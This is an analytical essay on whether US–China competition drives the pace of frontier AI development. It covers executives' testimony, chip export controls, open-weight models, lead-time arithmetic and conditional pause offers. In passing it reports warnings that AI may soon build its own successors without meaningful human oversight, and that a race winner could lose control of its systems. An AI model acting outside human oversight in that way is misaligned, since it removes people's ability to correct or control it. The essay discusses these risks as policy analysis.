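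The headline of Meyer's Fortune article, published the day OpenAI's letter appeared, summed up the letter fairly: *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (2025). Google's own response "largely echoed OpenAI's points", according to ETCentric's *OpenAI and Google Press for Relief on Copyright, State Laws* (2025).

Lehane also warned that if America didn't move fast to finance infrastructure, the money would flow to CCP-backed projects. He proposed tax credits, government purchase guarantees and quicker permits for power lines, which can take ten years or more to complete. China is a more plausible reason here, because a lack of power for data centres does limit how much AI a country can build. But he assumes that building more AI sooner is the right goal.

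### A hearing about winning

Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, he said he was confident that AGI would arrive during President Trump's term, and that an American-led version had to prevail over an authoritarian one. He again asked for more infrastructure.

The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked each witness who was winning and how far behind China was. Altman said American models were the best in the world, though "not a huge amount of time" ahead (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). To stay ahead, he wanted infrastructure and "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". When Cruz asked how harmful it would be to require government approval before companies released their models, Altman said it would be "disastrous". He argued that an AI system needs computing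 power, algorithms and data, and that if American rules restrict any of these too much, customers will choose a better product from elsewhere.

Cruz's question had invited that answer by calling the approval process "heavy-handed." When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He said that some policy was good, but that he had grown more afraid of it going too far. He also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk. Two years earlier he had openly supported calls for regulation. Because of China, he now judged rules by whether they slowed OpenAI down, though he did not oppose all of them.

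The witnesses described the race in different ways. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted would win. He noted that 4% of people live in the United States, 18% in China and 78% elsewhere. Altman agreed that adoption mattered a great deal, comparing it to the influence America gets from iPhones and Google's search engine.

A country has much less reason to skip safety tests in a race for customers than in a race to build the first overwhelmingly powerful system. Buyers abroad may prefer a product that a credible regulator has checked. Altman came close to saying this when he told Schatz that airline passengers don't think about testing the plane. They don't need to, because a regulator has already approved its design.

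### Amodei and the chips

Amodei accepts most of the same premises, but he has mainly asked for advanced chips to be kept from China. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies lead in AI. Tegmark, a physicist and critic of the AI race, writes that Amodei and RAND call this strategy an "entente".

DeepSeek seemed to undermine this plan in January 2025, when the Chinese company came close to the American frontier in spite of export controls. Some people concluded that the controls didn't work, but Amodei argued in an essay that month that they had become more important. NBC DFW reported that he didn't regard DeepSeek's staff as adversaries but wanted to keep the CCP from gaining technological advantages.

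He explained his reasoning at more length that March, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The cost of building a model of a given ability falls about fourfold every year, he said, so a cheaper model from China was roughly in line with the trend. But a company with more chips can still build a better model in any given year. If a model that once cost $1 billion now costs $10 million, $1 billion now buys a much better one. Export controls are meant to stop China from building that better model, so its ability to build the cheaper one doesn't show that they have failed.

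In the January essay, Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China couldn't get the chips, only America and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they could use it to build still better AI and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes this passage and says an American AI dystopia would be preferable to a Chinese one, but denies that these are the only options. The same objection applies to Altman's two futures.

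A more practical objection is that China could steal the finished model. The forum post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* quotes the essay and argues that China and several other countries could do so almost immediately. A possible answer in the same discussion is that China would still lack the chips to run enough copies to compete. Amodei takes theft seriously, and told the Council on Foreign Relations that a few lines of code could be a $100 million secret. But if theft is easy, every advance by an American company is also an advance for China, which is a reason to secure the laboratories before hurrying to build more valuable models.

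Others at Anthropic have also argued for chip controls. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power, and lagged meaningfully only in the last. If he is right, chips are the best place to apply pressure, but most of the American lead also depends on one advantage that the government could give away. President Trump later approved limited sales of Nvidia's chips to China. In February 2026 Amodei met Senator Elizabeth Warren, who then announced a bill with Senator Jim Banks to ban the sale of certain AI chips to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026).

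Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may speed China up, because its engineers have learned to do more with fewer chips. Amodei conceded in March that the controls might stimulate China's own chip industry. But he thought Nvidia was about four years ahead of Huawei, China's main producer. He expected the gap to take ten or twenty years to close, and the contest over AI to be decided before then.

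### How a chip ban could buy time

Warren and Banks don't run AI companies, and they can favour a chip ban without having an opinion on how fast Anthropic should go. The case for a ban requires only three of the premises: that AI brings power, that China would misuse it and that China might catch up. A ban that works lengthens American companies' lead, which makes it safer for them to slow down.

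Amodei's own figures can illustrate this. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, while spending on models grows about tenfold. If more spending buys proportionately more chips, the leader's effective computing power grows fortyfold a year. Suppose a follower has one sixteenth of the leader's chips and the same methods. If its chip supply also grows tenfold a year, it needs

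log 16 / log 40 ≈ 0.75 years

to reach the leader's present level, or about nine months. If export controls freeze its supply, it has only the fourfold gain in efficiency to rely on, and it needs

log 16 / log 4 = 2 years.

The freeze adds fifteen months to the lead without making the leader any faster. The calculation can also account for the Brookings objection that scarcity spurs efficiency. If the follower's engineers improve efficiency sixfold a year instead of fourfold, they catch up in about a year and a half, so the ban still helps, but less. The ban would fail outright only if they improved efficiency about fortyfold a year. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of China's actual position.

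In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei draws the same connection between chips and speed. He first argues, more explicitly than most, that nobody can slow down. If one company doesn't build powerful AI, he writes, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies slowed down, even under a law or agreement, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he sees no way to persuade them to stop. He therefore calls the idea of stopping the technology, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable".

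But he then describes a way to slow it slightly. If democracies deny chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies, they gain a few years, which they can use to build AI more carefully while still winning comfortably. Under this plan, China would stop being a reason for urgency once the chip controls worked. Common laws and industry standards would govern the race among the democracies' own companies.

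The plan has two gaps. First, Amodei doesn't say how large a lead would be comfortable. In the illustration above, a country that wants to stay a year ahead can't slow down at all if its lead is nine months, but has a full year to use if its lead is two years. Without a number, he can always say that the lead isn't long enough yet. Second, chip controls don't reduce competition within the United States. Unless the same laws apply to all American companies, one that uses the extra time to be careful may fall behind another.

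He said in January that American policymakers had largely rejected both chip controls and judicious regulation, which would explain why the extra time was not available. But by June he was calling existing controls a major contributor to the American lead, which suggests that some of that time was available.

In the same essay, Amodei ranks the CCP first among the actors who might use AI to seize or entrench power, ahead of democratic governments and AI companies. He fears that it might use AI to dominate other countries and to repress the Chinese people so thoroughly that they could never remove it. He thinks the Chinese people are the most likely victims. He also argues that a balance of power among countries wouldn't protect them, since each government could still repress its own population.

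Developing AI faster in the United States might help deter an attack abroad, but it does nothing directly for a dissident in China. Withholding chips from China at least makes mass surveillance there more expensive. So if repression inside China is the main worry, it is a much better reason for export controls than for American companies to build faster.

Amodei wants more than chip restrictions. In the DeepSeek essay he said that export controls were no way to "duck the competition", and that companies in democracies must ultimately have better models than Chinese companies. Anthropic has told the US government that the first nation to develop powerful AI, perhaps by 2027, will gain a decisive strategic advantage. That is a reason both to restrict chips immediately and to develop AI faster. Amodei has also asked for more power plants. In March 2025 he estimated that the industry would need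 about fifty more gigawatts of power by 2027 to fully run the AI he was describing, which he said was as much as the entire American grid had added in 2024.

### Opposite requests

By June 2026 Amodei and Altman had both cited China to argue for nearly opposite rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing the US Marines of the Second World War. He asked for tighter chip controls and a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. But he also wanted American rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of a model that failed.

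This is a form of prior approval, which Altman had called disastrous for the race with China. Amodei's proposal is narrower than what Cruz described, and he made it a year later, after AI had become much better at finding security flaws. Still, they can't both be right that competition with China supports their position. Which of them is right depends on whether America can spare the time for testing. A six-week test is a serious delay if America's lead is two months, but a minor one if it is two years. Neither leader has publicly compared the length of the test with the length of the lead, though that would be the obvious way to settle their disagreement.

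| Speaker | Occasion | What the speaker asked for, citing China | Would it make a slower pace safer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman | Newspaper article, July 2024 | Security, data centres, export rules, global norms | Security and norms would |
| OpenAI | White House submission, March 2025 | Fair use, relief from state laws, infrastructure, chip controls | Only the chip controls |
| Altman | Senate hearing, May 2025 | Infrastructure, no prior approval | No |
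| Amodei | Essay and interview, early 2025 | Chip controls, security, more energy | Chip controls and security would |
| Amodei | Essay, January 2026 | No chips, chip-making tools or data centres for the CCP | Yes, and he says so |
| Amodei | Essay, June 2026 | Chip controls, compulsory tests, a coalition of democracies | Yes |

OpenAI and Anthropic agree more about chip exports than about regulation. OpenAI's Lehane wanted to keep strict controls on sales to China and suggested extending them to more kinds of chips. The companies differed more over sales to other countries. The Biden administration's diffusion rule divided the world into three tiers and limited how many chips countries in the middle tier could buy. Anthropic's Amodei was "a big supporter" of the rule. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move many more countries into the top one and remove that tier's caps on computing power,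 so that more of the world would build on American technology.

Some people go further and argue that America wins by spreading its technology as widely as possible. Amodei thinks this mistakes something much more dangerous for an ordinary trade contest. He compares selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. The comparison holds only if AI soon becomes as powerful as he expects. If AI turns out to be more like mobile phones, Smith's race for customers is the one that matters.

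### Open or restricted models

Both sides of the argument about open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, also cite China. Altman told the Senate that America should lead in both open and closed models, and promised to release an open one that summer so that people would "build on the US stack". Senator Ted Budd had suggested that developers in poorer countries might otherwise build on Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. In its submission to the White House, OpenAI had already called the choice between open and closed models a false one.

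The question became more urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 matched frontier systems. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes the competing responses. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed his letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Amodei called for mandatory safety tests, tighter chip controls and limits on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. He did not ask for a general ban on open models.

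Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a way to keep a handful of companies and governments from controlling the future. According to Axios, he and Huang both feared that concentrated control would weaken America. Concern about China may therefore support Zuckerberg's case, but he mainly fears gatekeepers, who could be American. A leader with this view need not want AI development to slow down, or blame China because it hasn't.

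The case for releasing models openly depends on what winning means. Giving away a good model is an effective way to attract foreign developers if the goal is to make them depend on American technology. But if the goal is to stay ahead of China in capability, giving away America's best model is self-defeating, because Chinese companies can download it too and border controls can't stop them. The developer also can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

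This conflict is less severe for a model no better than the best Chinese one already available. Releasing a model equal to Kimi K3 would give Chinese laboratories little they lacked, and might win over some foreign developers. Releasing one a year ahead of Kimi K3 could give those laboratories up to a year of progress. A leader could therefore support open models slightly behind the frontier and restrictions at the frontier without contradiction. OpenAI has come close to this position by backing open American models while selling closed ones.

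### The coalition and those outside it

Altman and Amodei have both proposed coalitions of democracies, but they have described China's role differently. In 2024 Altman wanted to work with China on norms. In March 2025 Amodei supported the American government's dialogue with China but didn't expect much from it. He said he could imagine laws restraining companies in America and allied democracies, but found it hard to imagine America and China slowing down significantly for each other. He was more hopeful about a narrow agreement on AI systems that act against human interests, particularly if strong evidence of the danger appeared.

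The claim that China would keep going has an important exception. A government that refuses to give up economic growth and military power may still agree not to build a system it can't control, since that system would threaten it too. In January 2026 Amodei made a similar exception for biological weapons, noting that even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks. His argument that China makes restraint impossible is therefore weakest for loss of control and bioterrorism, two of the dangers he worries about most.

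Amodei's 2026 coalition would start with democracies and make membership more attractive over time. Ideally, he wrote, the whole world would eventually join. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that countries are unlikely to cooperate with rules that advanced economies have designed without them. It also argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei thinks, governance must extend beyond democracies. A coalition whose purpose includes denying chips to China will probably also find it harder to get China's help with anything else. Amodei could reply that a partial system is better than none.

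### Hassabis and Musk

China plays a smaller part in the other leaders' explanations. Hassabis has mentioned it as a reason a pause would need to be worldwide, and as one side of a second race alongside the one between companies. But in July 2026, when he proposed a body to test frontier models before release, he did not make it conditional on China doing the same. Axios reported that the industry would pay for the body, the federal government would oversee it, and its voluntary reviews could later become binding. This is closer to Amodei's position than to Google's in its 2025 submission, which asked for much the same relief as OpenAI did.

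Musk's recorded reasons for founding OpenAI and xAI did not concern China either. He feared that a single company would control AI, and that fear could have led him to start both even without a Chinese AI industry.

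## Is China in fact forcing the pace?

When leaders say that China is forcing them to hurry, they are claiming both that Chinese laboratories are close behind the American ones and that the Chinese government is trying to build AGI first. The laboratories could be close behind without any such government plan, simply because they make good products, and American companies would still lose customers to them. But the leaders also say that losing to China would be a military disaster, and Beijing's intentions matter a great deal to that claim. Those intentions also affect whether China would agree to slow down.

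### What China says it is doing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks the race with China is largely a Western story. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes at length. He finds that the stronger versions of the story, in which the winner dominates the world, come almost entirely from the West. He does think U.S. companies are racing. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy that puts long-term development first.

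The fullest evidence from China is in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which Yi-Ling Liu based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through existing industries, mostly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The latest Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but doesn't commit to a particular approach. China's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, which changed every country that adopted them without giving the first country to adopt them permanent control of the rest.

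According to Liu, the Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which would be necessary for any serious state project to build AGI. Private money is scarcer than in the United States. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that do talk about AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

The published plans are weak evidence, since a government would leave a secret AGI project out of them. The lack of pooled computing power is better evidence because data centres are hard to hide. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that American intelligence could track Chinese projects partly through the electricity their data centres draw from the grid.

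Claims of a secret Chinese project date back to at least 2017, when Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites.

Two academic papers agree that China isn't racing yet. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) doubts that a race to AGI is under way, although it says the rhetoric has shifted towards one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) reaches the same view. It finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and points out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling chips to China, which a government in an all-out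 race would be unlikely to do.

These works are less independent than they look. The same two philosophers wrote or co-wrote both papers, the newer one relies on Ó hÉigeartaigh for its claim about who promotes the story, and Liu is his co-author. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reaches a related conclusion from a separate literature review, finding that talk of an AI cold war owes most to officials and policy commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security. The story could still be true even if the people promoting it have an interest in doing so.

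### The case that China is racing

There is also substantial evidence that China is forcing the pace. Amadori and colleagues note that the Chinese government has announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in AI and robotics. They also cite reports that leading Chinese AI figures were warned to stay away from the United States, in case they gave away secrets or the Americans detained them. These reports weaken the argument that China shows none of the secrecy of an arms race.

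The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. Chinese companies have less money than their American rivals, but DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, have shown how much a company can do with less. A guest on the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* says China is in "a different kind of race", or several at once, one of which is to keep pace with American models.

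Amodei also argues that coming second would be dangerous. He shares the view, which Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine", that a small lead in AI could become a lasting one and let the leader develop weapons and defences that nobody else can match. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that China could use such a lead to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He also expects Chinese projects to risk losing control of AI in ways that American companies are trying to avoid.

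Ó hÉigeartaigh considers it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about what China is doing now, and China's approach could change. A government that treats AI like electricity might start treating it like a nuclear weapon within a year, after seeing what the latest models can do. Rendall and colleagues say only that China isn't obviously racing, "at any rate in public".

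Even someone who thinks Beijing is probably not racing can reasonably want insurance in case it is. Anthropic makes this case in its two scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies start from a very strong position and mainly have to avoid squandering it. The title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, goes further and treats Amodei's own proposal as a way of wasting that advantage.

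Insuring against a change of course by China is a good reason to keep a lead, but a poor reason to go as fast as possible. If China changed course tomorrow, it would still need to gather chips, power and engineers, and American companies would have some of that time to respond. The argument for full speed holds only if China is already racing, or is so close that any delay would be fatal.

### How racing can produce a rival

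Racing can also lead the other side to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that racing might make sense if the opponent were certain to race, but they argue that this isn't certain and that each side's behaviour affects the other's.

Their own payoffs for a prisoner's dilemma can show how much this matters. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Let r be the chance that China races if America does, and n the chance that it races if America holds back. America can then expect

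4 − 2r from racing, and 3 − 3n from holding back.

If China is equally likely to race whether or not America does, racing always gives America more. But suppose China has a 90% chance of racing if America does and only a 20% chance if it doesn't. America's expected payoff is then 2.2 from racing and 2.4 from holding back, so it should hold back. If the 90% falls to 70%, the payoff from racing rises to 2.6, and America should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact payoffs, but the calculation shows that the two sides disagree about how much America's choice affects China's. A leader who says China "would simply keep going" is claiming that it has little effect.

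Nobody knows r or n, but Liu reports one piece of evidence that they differ. In July 2025, when the US government published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is a single remark, but it comes from someone involved in the Chinese debate.

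A race could also end badly for whoever is ahead. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were nearing AGI. Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of a race: that it might lead to war, that America might lose, and that the winner might lose control of what it has built.

### How far ahead are the American companies?

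Estimates of the American lead have shrunk. In January 2025 Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, said American companies were "probably a year-plus ahead in models" (Bloomberg, 2025, *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley’s Assumptions About AI Costs*). A year later Hassabis told CNBC that Chinese models might be "only a matter of months behind" (Gülen, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*). Kimi K3 matched frontier systems in July 2026. In October, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) still put the American lead in research at a few months.

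Chinese companies can be close behind the American leaders without being about to overtake them. A company that catches up by copying runs out of things to copy when it reaches the front. Hassabis thought Chinese companies had yet to make breakthroughs of their own, and he blamed this more on "mindset" than on a shortage of technology, according to TechCentral.ie. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing the American giants within three to five years at less than 20%, because the American companies have so much more computing power.

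Parrack, who works at the research organisation Forethought, thinks America's real advantage is computing power. He estimates that America has about nine times as much of it for AI as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a leading Chinese one. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, so he thinks this might make the American laboratory about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability.

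This is hard to reconcile with the shrinking gap. A laboratory that did research 1.9 times as fast as its rival would gain almost eleven months on it every year, yet estimates of the gap fell from more than a year to a few months. Perhaps Porat and Hassabis were measuring different things, or Chinese engineers achieved more than one would expect with their chips. Parrack's figure may also describe the near future better than the past, since computing power produces more research as AI does more of the work. But the most obvious explanation is that Chinese companies learn a lot from American ones.

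It's also unclear what counts as a lead. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, points out that America could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a lead is dangerous only if it lets one side do something specific to the other, such as launch a cyberattack the other can't detect or recover from. A model's rank on a leaderboard is poor evidence of that ability.

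*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes some evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress in the past, and warns that leaders who wrongly believe a race is close may take unnecessary risks. Underestimating Chinese progress would be just as serious a mistake for anyone who thinks a Chinese victory would be permanent.

### Slowing by as much as the lead

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a limit on how far democracies could safely slow down. As Bauschard summarizes it, they can slow only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the CCP. If they slow more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had suggested something similar in June 2024, when he wrote that America could "cash in" parts of its lead to get safety right.

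The arithmetic is simple. Let L be the lead, measured in months of progress at normal speed, and let s and f be the leader's and follower's speeds as fractions of normal. Every month, the follower gains f − s on the leader, so the lead lasts

L / (f − s) months.

A lead of six months is consistent with Hassabis's and Parrack's estimates. If the leader slowed to half speed and the follower kept its current pace, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and last 12 months. With the leader at three-quarters speed, it would last 24 months.

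A leader that slows down until an independent follower catches up delays AI by exactly the length of its lead, however it spreads out the slowdown. With a 6-month lead, it can run at half speed for 12 months and make 6 months of progress, or at three-quarters speed for 24 months and make 18 months of progress. Either way, it reaches any later level of capability 6 months late, so the three-quarters-speed slowdown gives no more time for safety work even though it lasts twice as long.

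Amodei writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, but a six-month lead over an independent follower provides only half a year of extra time. To gain more, America would need a longer lead or a follower that also slowed down, whether by agreement or for some other reason.

Copying is one such reason. Suppose 40% of the follower's progress comes from studying and imitating the leader's models. When the leader drops to half speed, that part of the follower's progress halves, so the follower slows to 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 of its normal speed. The lead now lasts 6 / (0.8 − 0.5) = 20 months, and the delay grows to 10 months.

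| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | How long a six-month lead lasts | Extra time gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | Unchanged | 12 months | 6 months |
| Three-quarters | Unchanged | 24 months | 6 months |
| Half | 0.8 of normal | 20 months | 10 months |
| Three-quarters | 0.9 of normal | 40 months | 10 months |

If a share k of the follower's progress comes from the leader, the extra time is L / (1 − k). For Amodei's extra year, k would have to be one half, and for two years, three quarters. Nobody has measured k reliably. *America First* calls it very plausible, though speculative, that coordinated pacing in the United States would also slow open models from the rest of the world. It also notes that companies could slow their releases more than their internal work, which would leave followers with less to copy and might preserve more of the lead.

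### The assumptions behind the rule

The rule assumes that somebody can measure the lead. Suppose American companies think they are six months ahead, but the true figure is three. They go to half speed for a year, expecting to finish level with China. Instead, China catches up after six months and is three months ahead by the end of the year. Which estimate of the lead is cautious depends on which risk someone fears more. Someone who fears China more than an AI accident will assume the lead is short and keep going, while someone who fears an accident more will assume it is long and slow down.

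The basic version of the rule also assumes that the follower's progress doesn't depend on the leader's. A follower that copies from public models slows down when the leader does, which helps the leader in this calculation. Theft doesn't help the leader, because it could eliminate most of the lead overnight. Parrack argues that American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a state, and counts time to improve security among the benefits of pacing.

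The last assumption is that whoever gets there first gains a decisive advantage. If that is wrong, losing the lead would only put America slightly behind for a while, as companies often are, and it could speed up again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring complete domination. Parrack notes that if the two countries' models were equally good, America could still run about nine times as many of them. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence.

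Amodei has a serious reply to this. He thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its successors. If so, a lead of a few months might soon become impossible to close. But then his rule would also allow too much delay. A country that used its whole lead for caution would be level with its rival at the critical moment, with roughly even chances of losing. It would want to keep some of its lead, so it could delay even less than the table suggests. The winner also gains the advantage only if it controls its AI, which the delay was meant to ensure.

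### How much of the speed can China explain?

China gives American companies a reason to keep up a minimum speed, but it doesn't explain any speed above that. If Parrack is right that a leading American laboratory can do research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, it could keep pace at about 53% of its full speed, so China would account for roughly half of its speed. If Chinese laboratories move as fast as American ones, as the shrinking gap suggests, China could account for nearly all of it, although the American laboratory could still pause once, for as long as its lead, without falling behind. But if Chinese laboratories move that fast by copying American ones, part of their speed comes from the American companies themselves.

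The history suggests that China has played a smaller role. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, and Google sped up after 2022 because of ChatGPT. American companies were already racing each other when Porat put their lead over China at more than a year. By Amodei's rule, they could have delayed by a year or more at that point. He writes that he didn't want a delay in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for safety researchers to have learned much from the extra time, a reason unrelated to China.

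Competition with China also can't explain why companies rush to release models days or weeks sooner. If a company's nearest Chinese rival is several months behind, that rival gives it little reason to release a model a week before another American company does, though it may have good commercial reasons to do so. Karpf's description of the industry as a handful of companies in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash" fits this behaviour much better.

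Competition with China also doesn't explain much of the resistance to modest safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%, while the United States has a tenfold advantage in computing power. The estimate doesn't cover a long pause, but most people who want one are asking for China to pause too.

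The companies' speed is partly outside their control. Hassabis told Semafor in January 2026 that shortages of parts such as high-bandwidth memory were limiting how fast the industry could grow (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). Going as fast as possible can also be slower in the end. Parrack notes that by October 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A company that avoided such setbacks by moving more steadily might lose no ground to China.

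The strongest case that China is forcing the pace is recent. Since early 2026, Chinese companies have been close enough behind that America could plausibly lose its lead if it alone slowed down for a year or more. But American companies could probably delay by a few months and stay ahead, even if China never slowed down. Before 2025, American companies were hurrying mostly because they were competing with each other.

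## On what conditions have the leaders offered to slow down?

A leader who blames a rival can also promise to slow down if the rival does. Outsiders can test that promise more easily than blame alone, because they can see whether the leader slows down once the condition is met. They need to know who must act first, what would count as acting, how anyone would check it and how far the leader would then slow down. The offers that AI leaders made in 2026 usually leave out at least one of these details.

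Even sincere conditional offers can fail to slow anyone down. Suppose company A promises to slow down if B does, and B promises to slow down if A does. Both keep their word if they both slow down, but also if they both go on racing, since neither has met the other's condition. To get a slowdown, one of them has to slow down first without a condition, or both have to agree on a date to do it together.

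### Hassabis and Amodei at Davos

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulators and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the journalist Robert Wright's newsletter. He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use" unless the whole world agreed, "at least on some kind of minimum standards".

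Chang supplied the condition herself and asked only what Hassabis would advocate. He didn't say whether Google DeepMind would pause, for how long, or who would inspect the others, although in 2023 he had objected to a proposed pause partly because nobody could have monitored it. He also gave two very different versions of the condition. A worldwide pause would stop the race for a while, but a worldwide minimum standard might only require everyone to run the same safety tests, which could leave the pace almost unchanged.

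Wright thought this was easy for Hassabis to say, since nobody expects all the other companies to agree soon. The expected cost of a promise is roughly the cost of keeping it multiplied by the chance of having to keep it. If, to use invented figures, a worldwide pause would cost Google $50 billion and has a 1% chance of happening, the promise costs $500 million on average, and less if Google could break it quietly. A "yes" is still somewhat informative because a leader can say no, as Zuckerberg did eight months later when he rejected even a coordinated slowdown.

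Hassabis also shared a stage with Amodei that week. Hassabis thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, while Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything within one or two years. According to the World Economic Forum's machine-made transcript, Hassabis said that "a slightly slower pace" than even his own forecast might be good, but that it would require some coordination.

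Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline and wished they had five to ten years. When Minton Beddoes said "you could just slow down", Amodei replied that they couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was very hard to make an enforceable agreement with them. If America didn't sell China the chips, he said, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out.

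This offer is more definite than Hassabis's because it specifies that the US government must refuse to sell chips. The government could do this without China's consent, so the condition is also much easier to meet than a worldwide pause. But Amodei doesn't commit to slowing down by any particular amount. Going from one or two years to five or ten would mean a delay of three to nine years. In September he was writing about the benefits of "even an extra year or two".

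The offer also leaves out OpenAI, Meta and xAI, none of which was represented on the stage. Even if China had no chips, these companies would still have been competing with Amodei and Hassabis. Amodei may have been speaking loosely, or he may have thought that if two of the leaders agreed, the others would join them.

### From a pause mechanism to a petition

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way of pausing AI, according to Axios. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic was asking others to help create a means of slowing down, but it didn't promise to slow down on any particular date.

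Anthropic has also said that a pause by one company would achieve little, because it "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the "wider deliberative process" that was missing. The remark apparently comes from Anthropic's June warning. The newsletter The Deep View attributed it to the company, and Stephen Downes repeats it in a commentary on Amodei's September essay.

This argument doesn't depend on China. It says society at large must act first, by deciding how it wants AI to develop. That condition is hard to check, because nobody can say when a society has deliberated enough.

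One company may also have more influence than the argument implies. If a leading developer stopped work and explained why, legislators and voters would probably pay attention. In September, an Anthropic researcher took the much smaller step of resigning with a public warning. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) credits this resignation with bringing the safety debate to public attention that week. The resignation doesn't show that a pause would have worked, but it suggests that one party's action can start deliberation.

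In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made their own request in the "Pacing the Frontier" petition for an international framework. They addressed it to the American government, so under their proposal the United States would act first and other countries would follow. The signatories can't commit their employers to anything. But more than 1,200 people at competing companies endorsed the petition, which makes it harder for any one leader to say that only the rivals' staff want to race.

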